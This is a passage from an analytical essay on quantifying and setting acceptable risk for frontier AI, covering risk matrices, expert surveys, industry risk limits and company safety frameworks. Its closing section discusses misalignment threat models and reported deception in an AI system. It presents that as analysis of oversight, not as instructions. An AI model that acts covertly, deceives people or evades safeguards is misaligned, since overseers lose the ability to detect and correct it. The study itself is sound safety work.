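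This simplification is reasonable for equipment whose worst failure would kill a few hundred people at most, but for frontier AI it puts the harms that worry people most in the same category as an ordinary industrial accident.

An extended matrix replaces the open-ended category with more rows. In the illustrative version below, each row covers a factor of ten in deaths, up to the human population of about 8 billion. The columns show likelihood per year, and each column covers the range from the figure in its heading to ten times that figure. The first column also includes harms rarer than 1 in a billion, because nobody has good evidence for a smaller number.

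| Deaths | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| 10 to 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
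| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| 1 million to 10 million | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 million to 100 million | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 |
| 100 million to 1 billion | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 |
| 1 billion to 8 billion | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 18 | 19 |

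The number in each cell is its rank, which is the row number plus the column number. Because every step is a factor of ten, the rank $k$ also limits the expected deaths per year:

$$10^{k-11} \le \text{expected deaths per year} < 10^{k-9}$$

The lower limit doesn't hold for harms rarer than 1 in a billion. Each rank covers a factor of 100 in expected deaths, so neighbouring ranks overlap, and a hazard can rank higher than another but have fewer expected deaths. This happens with the hazard that would kill 11 people, which has rank 9, and the one that would kill 90, which has rank 8. But when two hazards are at least two ranks apart, the one with the higher rank always has more expected deaths.

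The illustrative attack goes in the row for 10 to 100 deaths and the column for 1 in 10,000, which gives it rank 8. A hypothetical pandemic that kills 20 million people and has a 2 in a million chance of happening each year has rank 12. Both are Serious in the military matrix, even though the pandemic's expected deaths are about 5,000 times higher. An attack defined as killing "50 or more" people could kill 5,000, so a careful assessor would estimate a separate frequency for each row the attack might reach.

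The ranks follow expected deaths, so frequent small accidents and rare disasters can get the same rank. A decision-maker who worries more about disasters can allow less risk in the lower rows when choosing which cells are acceptable.

Assessors can add three marks to each entry:

- Irreversibility: could anyone stop the harm or withdraw its cause once it had begun? Nobody can recall published weights, for example.
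- Strength of evidence: A for measured failure rates, B for tests or close comparisons, and C for judgement alone.
- Independent safeguards: how many safeguards have no known weakness in common? The illustrative attack has three safeguards, but an assessor who suspected that the account checks and the model's safeguard would fail together would write 2.

The marks do not change the rank. The likelihood already accounts for the safeguards, so lowering the rank for them would count them twice. The marks help assessors decide which of several scenarios with the same rank to study first, such as one that is irreversible, rests on judgement and has a single safeguard.

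An uncertain estimate should cover several cells of the matrix, because a single dot would not show the uncertainty. For example, a range of 1.5 to 15 successful attacks in 10,000 years covers ranks 8 and 9.

Adding columns to the matrix doesn't improve the evidence, however. Hardly any test of an AI model could distinguish a likelihood of 1 in 10 million from 1 in a billion, but choosing one over the other changes the rank by two. A developer can therefore lower the rank by asserting a smaller likelihood. The evidence mark makes this easier to notice but doesn't prevent it.

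### Published variants

Extended risk matrices have no single agreed form. The Department of Defense allows its branches to approve tailored versions of its tables. At the test centre mentioned above, the Department of the Air Force uses a local matrix and treats the standard's "High" as equivalent to its own "High".

The military standard has a second matrix for software, which is more relevant to AI. Engineers rate how much control the software has instead of likelihood, considering its autonomy and whether other equipment could tolerate its failure. They combine this rating with severity to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. A severe rating requires more of both but does not make a design unacceptable. Engineers therefore don't have to guess a failure rate for the software, but they have no estimate of risk until the testing is done.

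Wisakanto and colleagues' workbook for AI comes closest to the table above, with six severity bands and nine likelihood bands. Others have extended the severity scale to more types of harm instead of adding rows. A scale developed for a recent survey of AI experts has only five levels but defines each for ten types of harm, including damage to infrastructure, civil rights, democracy and privacy. Its Severe level runs up to 1 million deaths, and its Catastrophic level covers everything above that, so each spans about four rows of the extended matrix.

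### The MIT-led Delphi study

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used this scale with 272 experts from 37 countries. They followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

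The researchers divided AI risks into 24 types. Experts rated only the types they knew about, so each type had between 34 and 163 raters. For each type, an expert distributed 100 percentage points across the five severity levels according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no AI-specific safeguards ("business as usual") and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

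Under business as usual, experts on average gave 18 of the 24 types at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These four had the highest average severity:

| Type of risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities of AI systems | 21.5% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
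| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with pragmatic measures, five types stayed above 10%, including environmental harm and inequality, and all 24 stayed at 5% or more.

In these figures, "catastrophic" covers much more than mass death. A financial loss of $100 billion qualifies, as does the global collapse of democracy. MIT FutureTech, the research group that led the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm, so the 21% for cyberattacks and weapons is the chance of any catastrophic harm, not just of a million deaths. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial with six experts, partly because some AI risks already cause more damage than that. The change left a gap in the scale, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

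The experts also disagreed widely, which the averages don't show. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty about the panel's average, not the range of individual answers. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, especially where there are few precedents. On AI systems that pursue their own goals, for instance, comments in the supplement to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* range from predictions of sustained attacks on critical infrastructure to doubts that current systems have goals at all. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the most popular choice, cyberattacks and weapons, got only 26.8%.

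The panel's estimates may be biased upwards. People worried about AI are probably more likely to join such a study, and specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Few of the experts had direct knowledge of unreleased models, since only nine of those who named their type of employer worked at a frontier AI company.

These ratings describe the combined effect of all the world's AI systems, developers, attackers and governments over five years, so even perfectly calibrated ones couldn't settle whether to release a particular model. A weak model and a dangerous one would get the same 21%. The developer needs to know the marginal risk of one model, with its own safeguards and form of access, compared with the models people can already use. The types are also broad. "Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm" includes both a state's autonomous weapons and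 an amateur misusing a chatbot, and one developer's safeguards may affect only the amateur. The ratings are better suited to choosing which hazards an assessment should examine first.

### Adding risks across cells

A matrix ranks each scenario separately, so it does not show the total risk people face from all of them. Suppose a developer accepts any scenario with 10 to 100 deaths if its frequency is below 1 in 1,000 a year. The illustrative attack, at 1.5 in 10,000 a year, is well below the limit. Ten different scenarios with the same death toll and frequency would each pass too, but their combined frequency of 15 in 10,000 a year is one and a half times the limit.

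This also lets an engineer lower a hazard's rating without reducing the danger to people, by dividing it into more specific hazards. In the military matrix, a fatal hazard with a probability of 2 in 1,000 is High. If an engineer divides it into four hazards of 5 in 10,000 each, all four are Serious, and a less senior official can accept them.

The ranks can't be added, because there is no rule for how many Medium risks make a High one. An assessor has to add the underlying frequencies instead, as in Kaplan and Garrick's curve, and can then compare the total with a limit for the whole system.

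The expected number of events is the sum of the separate frequencies even when the scenarios are related, but the chance of at least one event depends on how they are related. If the 18 high-rated types in the Delphi study each had exactly a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if they were independent and 10% if the same event would trigger all of them. Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts for this probability, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

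Correlation also matters when a developer chooses safeguards. Cox (2009), in *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?*, criticised ranking measures by their separate benefits and funding them in that order until the budget is spent. The top two measures may stop the same attacks, and replacing one of them with a weaker measure that stops different attacks would often be better.

Adding up the risks from one model's scenarios still leaves out the risks from other developers' models. If ten developers each released a model with a total risk just under their limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, the public would face a total risk of nearly 1 in 100 a year.

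## How much risk is acceptable

The limit of 1 in 1,000 a year in the last example was arbitrary. To decide how much risk is acceptable, regulators in older industries can set a fixed limit, make operators keep reducing the risk as long as that is practicable, compare a new system with an existing one, or weigh the risk against the benefits. The choice of method reflects an ethical view, such as a concern for total welfare or for individual rights, though Koessler and colleagues observe that this view is rarely explicit.

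### Fixed limits

A risk threshold is a fixed limit set directly on how likely a given harm may be. The aviation and British figures below come from Koessler and colleagues. The American and French reactor figures come from Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, which compares AI with four other industries.

| Activity | Harm | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation | A failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing | 1 in 1 billion per flight-hour |
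| US reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year |
| US reactors | A large radioactive release | 1 in 1 million per reactor-year |
| French reactors | Damage to the core | 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year |
| British nuclear plants | Death of a member of the public | Unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, broadly acceptable below 1 in 1 million |

The aviation limit applies to each possible failure separately. An aircraft with 100 such possible failures, each exactly at the limit, would suffer one about once every 10 million hours.

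The American reactor limits are less binding than Behrens and Özcan suggest by describing them as requirements. In guidance quoted by Koessler and colleagues, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission instructs its staff to use its safety goals when judging whether plants in general need new rules. The goals are relative to the risks people already face. Since 1986, the commission has aimed for reactor accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' risk of accidental death, with a similar goal for cancer. The *Reactor Safety Study*'s estimate of one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years would meet the American figure for core damage but not the French one.

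A risk limit is hard to interpret unless it specifies the harms, the period and the place it covers. The American regulator of rocket launches used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. It later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which is close to the sum of the old limits.

The first difficulty in setting a risk limit for frontier AI is choosing the unit. If people had a billion conversations with a model every day, a limit of one catastrophe per billion conversations would allow a catastrophe every day. Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring risk over 12 months, which fits the business cycle but could miss slow harms, such as a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

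A more serious flaw of limits on individual risk is that they don't account for how many people could die at once. If an AI disaster had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing everyone on Earth, each person's yearly risk of dying in it would also be 1 in a million, which is on the edge of "broadly acceptable" for a British nuclear plant. Many regulators therefore set a second, societal limit for accidents that kill groups of people.

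### Limits for large accidents

Regulators often draw a societal limit as a line on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, $N$, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, $F$, of accidents that kill at least that many people. Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve for a system goes on the same diagram, and the system passes if its whole curve stays below the line.

A guideline from the UK's Health and Safety Executive gives one point on such a line: an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 (2 in 10,000) a year. If the safeguards failed independently, the illustrative attack would succeed with a frequency of 1.5 in 10,000 a year, just inside this limit. If the model's safeguard and the account checks had only 10% of their failures in common, the frequency would be 2.7 in 10,000 a year, which is over the limit.

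To extend the guideline to larger accidents, someone has to choose a slope. The simplest choice keeps frequency times deaths constant:

$$F \times N = \frac{1}{5{,}000} \times 50 = 0.01$$

For 8 billion deaths, the limit is 0.01 divided by 8 billion, or 1.25 in a trillion per year. A system whose curve lay exactly on this line from one death to 8 billion would cause about 0.23 deaths a year on average, and each tenfold range of deaths would contribute about equally to this average.

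A steeper line expresses a special aversion to large accidents. The Dutch nuclear rule that Koessler and colleagues describe allows accidents with $10n$ deaths a frequency of $10^{-5}/n^2$ a year, so ten times as many deaths requires a frequency a hundred times lower. The two lines quickly diverge:

| Deaths | UK guideline, constant product | Dutch nuclear rule |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
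| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion |
| 8 billion | 1.25 in 1 trillion | $1.6 \times 10^{-23}$ |

Neither regulator was considering human extinction, and the last row is only an extrapolation from their attitudes to smaller accidents. There is little agreement even about these. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of accidents killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million a year, for transporting dangerous substances in the UK, to 1 in 100 billion a year, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

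A record without catastrophes could not show that a frontier model meets a limit of 1.25 in a trillion per year. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 2.4 trillion years without a catastrophe, and the universe is about 14 billion years old.

Redundant safeguards do not reduce the risk to the limit either, because a single cause can disable all of them. If someone attempted the catastrophe once a year, twelve safeguards that each failed one time in ten would be enough if their failures were independent. But if one in a thousand of each safeguard's failures came from a cause that disabled all twelve, the catastrophe would have a frequency of about 1 in 10,000 per year, which is 80 million times the limit. The assessment could also be wrong. A 1 in 10,000 chance that the analysts have overlooked something that makes the true risk 1 in 1,000 adds 1 in 10 million to the total.

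Physicists have come closest to such a demonstration. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in 2000, some people feared that it would create a form of matter that could destroy the planet. According to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world*, a committee calculated upper limits on the probability of disaster from the fact that cosmic rays have bombarded the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. The limits ranged from 2 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000, depending on the assumptions. Even the lowest is above 1.25 in a trillion.

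No natural experiment of that kind exists for advanced AI. A developer can argue that a weak model lacks the abilities needed to cause a global catastrophe, but this argument gets harder to make as models improve. A developer that accepts the limit needs something close to a guarantee that its model won't cause such a catastrophe, while one that rejects the limit has to explain why it tolerates a higher risk of killing everyone than a chemical plant regulator's standards would imply is acceptable.

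### Three in a million

The best-known limit on the risk of human extinction dates from the Manhattan Project. Some of its scientists worried that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck recalled a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led one of the project's laboratories. By her account, he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculated chance was slightly lower.

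Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, denied this in 1976. He said there had never been such a probability, because ignition was impossible. AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, since he never disputed Buck's article. But he died three years after it appeared, so his silence is weak evidence.

If Buck was right, Compton's limit of three in a million was very lax by the standards of industrial safety. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, it meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. For that population, the constant-product line would allow a risk of only about 4 in a trillion a year, roughly 700,000 times less. But Compton's figure was for a single test, and he believed that stopping might lose the war. Even so, he told Buck that Nazi slavery would be better than risking the end of mankind.

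Later proposals differ even more. One of the papers on the Brookhaven collider called a 2 in 100 million risk of catastrophe a "safe and stringent upper bound". The physicist Adrian Kent replied that, with 6 billion people alive, this meant 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would let the experiment proceed if it were certain to kill 120 people. Starting from the limits for radiation hazards, he proposed a limit of $10^{-15}$ a year, or $10^{-22}$ if future generations count. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has written that he might accept a 2% chance of extinction from AI in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths.

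The Brookhaven committee originally described its results as a comfortable margin of error, but in the final version of its paper it declined to say what probability would be acceptable. The physicists' expertise let them estimate the risk, but it gave them no special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed risk limit gives a developer no reason to make a model any safer once the model meets it. The ALARP rule, which comes from British workplace safety law of 1974, addresses this by requiring operators to make risk as low as reasonably practicable. Regulators usually combine it with two fixed levels. Risk above the upper level is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two levels, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit.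 Below the lower level, the operator need do little more.

An operator has to justify each safeguard it leaves out, and the regulator judges each site separately. In the illustrative example, suppose better account checks failed 5% of the time instead of 10%. Successful attacks would fall from 1.5 to 0.75 per 10,000 years. At 50 deaths per attack, this would save about 0.004 lives a year. If preventing a death is worth $10 million and a cost is "grossly disproportionate" when it exceeds ten times the benefit, the developer would have to pay for the improvement if it cost less than about $375,000 a year.

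The same calculation gives a very different answer for the worst harms. If AI had a 1 in a million chance each year of killing 8 billion people, halving that chance would save 4,000 expected lives a year, worth $40 billion before any multiplier. The developer's duty therefore depends mostly on whether the assessor includes a scenario whose likelihood nobody can measure.

ALARP has other weaknesses. Critics quoted by Koessler and colleagues call it vague and say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. In frontier AI, it is unclear which measures count as practicable. A developer can always wait six months for better safeguards, but whether that is practicable depends on how much weight one gives to lost revenue or a competitor's lead. But ALARP has a practical advantage over a fixed limit, because a regulator can see that a cheap, effective safeguard is missing without knowing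 the total risk to within a factor of ten.

### Comparison with what already exists

French railway engineers use a rule called GAMAB, short for "globalement au moins aussi bon", or "overall at least as good". It requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones. The new system may be worse in one respect if it makes up for this in another. The engineers don't have to decide how many deaths are acceptable, because passengers already use the existing system.

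GAMAB works when the existing system has a long record and the new one does the same job. No existing system does everything a frontier model does, so AI developers usually consider only the model's marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms, because the same percentage increase adds many more deaths from a common cause, such as heart attacks, than from a rare one, such as shark attacks.

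The answer depends on the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) found that its six members handled this differently:

| Company | Baseline in June 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Publicly available research and existing tools |
| Anthropic | The situation in 2023, for a model without safeguards; it could reconsider the required safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones |
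| Google | No fixed baseline; its precautions could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones |
| Meta | What people could achieve with existing tools, including other frontier models |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools and information, including models with published weights |
| OpenAI | It could adjust its safeguards if another company released a similar system without comparable ones |

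As a condition of the change, OpenAI and Anthropic each promised to remain more protective than the competitor in question. OpenAI also had to announce the change publicly and confirm that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic has since replaced this version of its policy.

The case for marginal risk is that withholding a model prevents little harm if criminals can get an equally useful one elsewhere. A fixed standard can also penalise the more careful company, which loses customers to rivals while the public remains in danger.

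The main objection is what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". Suppose a rule lets each new model add up to 10% to the risk from the models already available. Twenty-four releases that each added the full 10% would raise the frequency from the illustrative 1.5 attacks in 10,000 years to almost 15, even though every developer had obeyed the rule. If the baseline stayed fixed at 1.5, the second of these releases would break the limit.

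The Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards "as stringent as the current ecosystem baseline" and share enough information about their safeguards to make this possible. This would keep a company from falling behind its competitors on safety, but all of them could still lower their standards together. Koessler and colleagues see a similar danger in taking into account models that competitors are expected to release, since each company could then justify acting recklessly by predicting that the others will too.

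A developer can reduce this problem by reporting both the increase in risk over currently available models and the increase since a fixed date. The first is relevant to whether withholding this model would help, and the second shows how far the whole industry has moved.

### Benefits and consent

Kaplan and Garrick objected that no risk is acceptable except in return for some benefit. Koessler and colleagues partly answer this by proposing that regulators consider benefits when they set a risk limit, so that a more useful technology can have a looser one. Once the limit is set, a company cannot use the benefits to justify exceeding it.

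Few regulators have set risk limits by systematically comparing costs and benefits. Most seem to copy another industry or country, which may explain why so many use an individual risk limit of 1 in a million a year. Shipping is an exception. Its regulators used aviation as a model because aviation has good data and an excellent safety record. They estimated aviation's benefit per death, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied the same ratio to ships.

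Revenue is a poor measure of AI's potential benefits, since a scientific discovery can be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford proposal that grew out of a meeting of experts, favors counting benefits eventually. But it notes that benefits are diffuse and even harder to estimate than harms, and that nobody knows how to compare economic growth with expected deaths from terrorism. Until this changes, it would base the tiers on harm alone. This approach is cautious, but it leaves out the harm of withholding a model that would have saved lives.

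Comparing total costs with total benefits also doesn't show who bears the costs, who gets the benefits, or who agreed to the risk. A skydiver's risk of death is a few in a million per jump, about the same as Compton's reported limit, but the skydiver chooses to take it. Only a small group of scientists and officials knew about the risk of igniting the atmosphere until years later. With frontier AI, customers can accept a company's terms of service, but a hospital patient whose records are lost in a cyberattack never agreed to the risk.

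Regulators cannot get individual consent from everyone on Earth, but they can consult the public before setting a risk limit or give more protection to people who cannot easily protect themselves. For example, American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits near schools, hospitals and prisons.

Regulators could also consider what risks the public would accept. Caputo and colleagues suggest surveying those affected or studying the risks they already take, though they leave open how society should make the final choice. The risks people already take may be a poor guide, because people may accept much more risk for their own convenience, as when they drive, than from a stranger's product. Survey answers may also be unreliable, because few people have a settled opinion on whether the limit for a catastrophe should be 1 in a million or 1 in a billion.

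Scientists have sometimes paused research when they could not estimate its risk. In 1974, a committee of biologists called for a moratorium on some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers complied, and a conference the next year allowed most of the work to resume under strict rules. The committee's chairman, Paul Berg, later said that they had overestimated the danger but had no data at the time. The field later relaxed its rules as evidence accumulated.

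### Capability thresholds or risk thresholds

Most AI companies avoid these calculations by using capability thresholds. They specify an ability, such as giving substantial help with a biological weapon, and promise stronger safeguards if a model has it. The argument for thresholds is that testers can measure an ability much more reliably than anyone can estimate how many people will misuse it and how successfully. Companies can also act on a test result before any harm has occurred.

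The weakness of capability thresholds is that a model's abilities only partly determine its risk. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies setting these thresholds have mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, not how likely that is. A threshold may then be too strict if few people would misuse the ability, or too lax if many would. Thresholds for different abilities may also correspond to very different amounts of risk, so a company may spend heavily on the smaller danger.

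Koessler and colleagues propose using a risk threshold to help set the capability threshold. The company first decides how much harm is acceptable, then analyzes how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, and finally works out the capability level at which the risk would exceed the limit.

In the illustrative example with independent safeguards, the frequency of successful attacks is the number of attempts by capable groups multiplied by 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05. Staying within the UK guideline of 2 in 10,000 allows at most 0.4 attempts a year, compared with 0.3 now. A model reaches the capability threshold when it would enable enough new groups to raise attempts above 0.4 a year. But if the first two safeguards share 10% of their failures, the maximum falls to about 0.22 attempts a year, and the current model is already past the threshold.

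A small change in one uncertain number can move the threshold a long way. Koessler and colleagues accept this and advise that, for now, risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. They also warn that a hard numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low risk estimates. One remedy is to have different assessors estimate different steps of an attack, so that none controls the result.

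The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two types of threshold in companies' policies. An "enabling capability threshold" identifies an ability that could lead to extreme harm without extra safeguards. A model that crosses it must then meet an "acceptable development or deployment threshold", which takes account of safeguards, the form of release and how well society could cope. This split is sensible because a company doesn't have to design costly safeguards for abilities that no model has. However, companies use the second threshold to decide whether to proceed, and they mostly define it in words. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it, so two people could read the same test results and disagree about whether a model had passed.

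Caputo and colleagues would make the second step more explicit by sorting models into risk tiers according to expected harm. They would express risk as an X% chance of Y harm where possible, use representative scenarios where numbers would be too uncertain, and use capability thresholds where even scenarios failed. A developer could then choose the cheapest safeguards that bring the model into an acceptable tier. They consider cybersecurity the best candidate for numbers, because many attacks are reported and small harms will probably appear before large ones.

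They also want a safety buffer, which would be larger for higher tiers and less accurate measurements. In the illustrative example, if the estimate could be ten times too low, a tenfold buffer would lower the limit from 2 attacks in 10,000 years to 0.2. The estimate of 1.5 would then be well above the limit. Developers could reduce the buffer by improving their measurements, which is a better incentive than rewarding them for low estimates.

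Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, focus on the upper end of the scale in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which drew on a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, industry, government and civil society. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) summarise the proposal in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, describing an intolerable-risk threshold as a measurable point at which a specific dangerous scenario becomes possible, with a margin of safety below it. The recommendations cover eight categories: weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, manipulation, deception, toxicity, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Company policies leave out most of the last five.

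This approach is appealing because people who can't agree on an exact level of acceptable risk may still agree that some outcomes are beyond any reasonable limit. It is also easier to judge whether a scenario is possible than to estimate its probability. But a threshold based on possibility has the same weakness as a capability threshold, since many things are possible but extremely unlikely.

These proposals all use capability tests, and none assumes that reliable probabilities will soon be available for every risk. They differ mainly in how much they would have a company depend on its risk estimates today. A capability threshold with an early warning is probably the safer trigger for action, since a company can apply it without waiting for a full risk estimate. But the company still needs a risk threshold to judge whether it set the capability threshold at the right level.

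There is more agreement on who should set the limits. Behrens and Özcan found that government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in nuclear power, food, medicine and aviation, and companies must prove they comply. Caputo and colleagues want governments and the public to define it for AI too, as do Newman and colleagues. Even the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, says that the final balance of risks and benefits requires public debate. Newman and colleagues argue that outside bodies should help set the thresholds, not just be consulted, and that industry groups funded almost entirely by developers cannot count as independent.

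### What twelve companies have committed to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 51%.

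Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the maximum risk it will accept. Meta scored highest at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%.

The policies tended to describe the severity of unacceptable harm but not its probability. OpenAI defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's threshold for misuse was more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from attacks with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Neither company stated what probability of such harm it would accept, so readers can't tell whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in a million chance would stop a release. Google DeepMind referred to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it, and explicitly set no acceptance criterion for models that pursue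 goals their developers did not intend.

The companies also said almost nothing about how they chose their risk tolerance, and hardly any mentioned outside advice or public input. None set a strict numerical target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass them.

The scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written, not what they did, and gave credit for having a commitment even if it was a poor one, so a company could have scored well by announcing an unacceptably high risk tolerance. Most of the researchers work at SaferAI, which helped write one of the twelve policies, the Emirati company G42's, and the criteria come from a framework that SaferAI researchers had proposed. The study also predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. But the finding about probabilities hardly depends on the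 scoring, since anyone can check whether a policy contains a probability.

A published threshold may not last, either. Stelling and colleagues note that a draft of xAI's policy contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August, omitted the thresholds.

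## A published assessment examined: Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026

A frontier safety policy sets out what a company intends to assess, and Anthropic also publishes the assessments. Its second *Risk Report* (2026) is 186 pages long, came out on 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July. The report's main claims are in words instead of frequencies, so it is more like a safety case than a PRA.

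### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, healthcare providers and high-rise builders have since adopted them.

For example, a developer might *claim* that its account checks stop nine attackers in ten. The *evidence* could be a trial in which hired testers got past the checks in 10 of 100 attempts. In the *argument*, the developer would explain why this evidence supports the claim outside the trial, for instance because the testers were about as skilled and persistent as real attackers and the checks work the same way on every route into the model.

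Engineers often draw a safety case as a tree, with the claim that the system is acceptably safe at the top, narrower claims below it, and evidence at the end of each branch. That evidence can include a PRA. Safety cases are attractive for AI because the evidence can also include things that have no failure rate, such as how a company trained its model.

### Models, threats and redactions

The report mainly covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased successor called Model 2. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), Anthropic's staff use Model 2 heavily to write software, generate training data and automate other engineering work. The company has no plans to release it. An assessment limited to public releases would have left out Model 2, the more capable of the two.

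A threat model describes how a particular kind of harm could come about. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, counts four:

- A misaligned model, meaning one that acts on aims its developers did not intend, causes a catastrophe in a high-stakes setting.
- AI speeds up AI research so much that safety work cannot keep pace.
- A model helps someone make a chemical or biological weapon of a known kind.
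- A model helps someone develop a new kind.

The Risk Report has no separate threat model for cyberattacks by people who misuse a model, so it would cover the illustrative attack only if a misaligned model carried it out.

Anthropic removed some passages before publication. They include details of cybersecurity results, according to *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* in the Japanese trade publication ITmedia. The company had also changed two of its thresholds since the February report, one for automated AI research and one for new kinds of weapon. Changing a threshold may correct a mistake, but it makes a rating harder to compare with the previous one.

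### Eight claims about misalignment

The misalignment section takes up more than a third of the report, and its argument rests on eight claims. The page counts below are approximate and don't measure quality, but they give some idea of how the support is divided among the claims.

| | Subject of the claim | Anthropic's conclusion | Pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert abilities | Unlikely | 9 |
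| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low | 3 |
| 3 | Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely | 12 |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low | 2 |
| 5 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely | 10 |
| 6 | Safeguards mitigate catastrophic harm from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely | Under 1 |
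| 7 | The threat modelling is sufficient | Yes | 2 |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low | Under 1 |

Covert abilities are roughly those a model would need to do harm without anyone noticing. Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour in almost every context, while context-dependent misalignment might appear only in some, such as when the model works on a particular subject.

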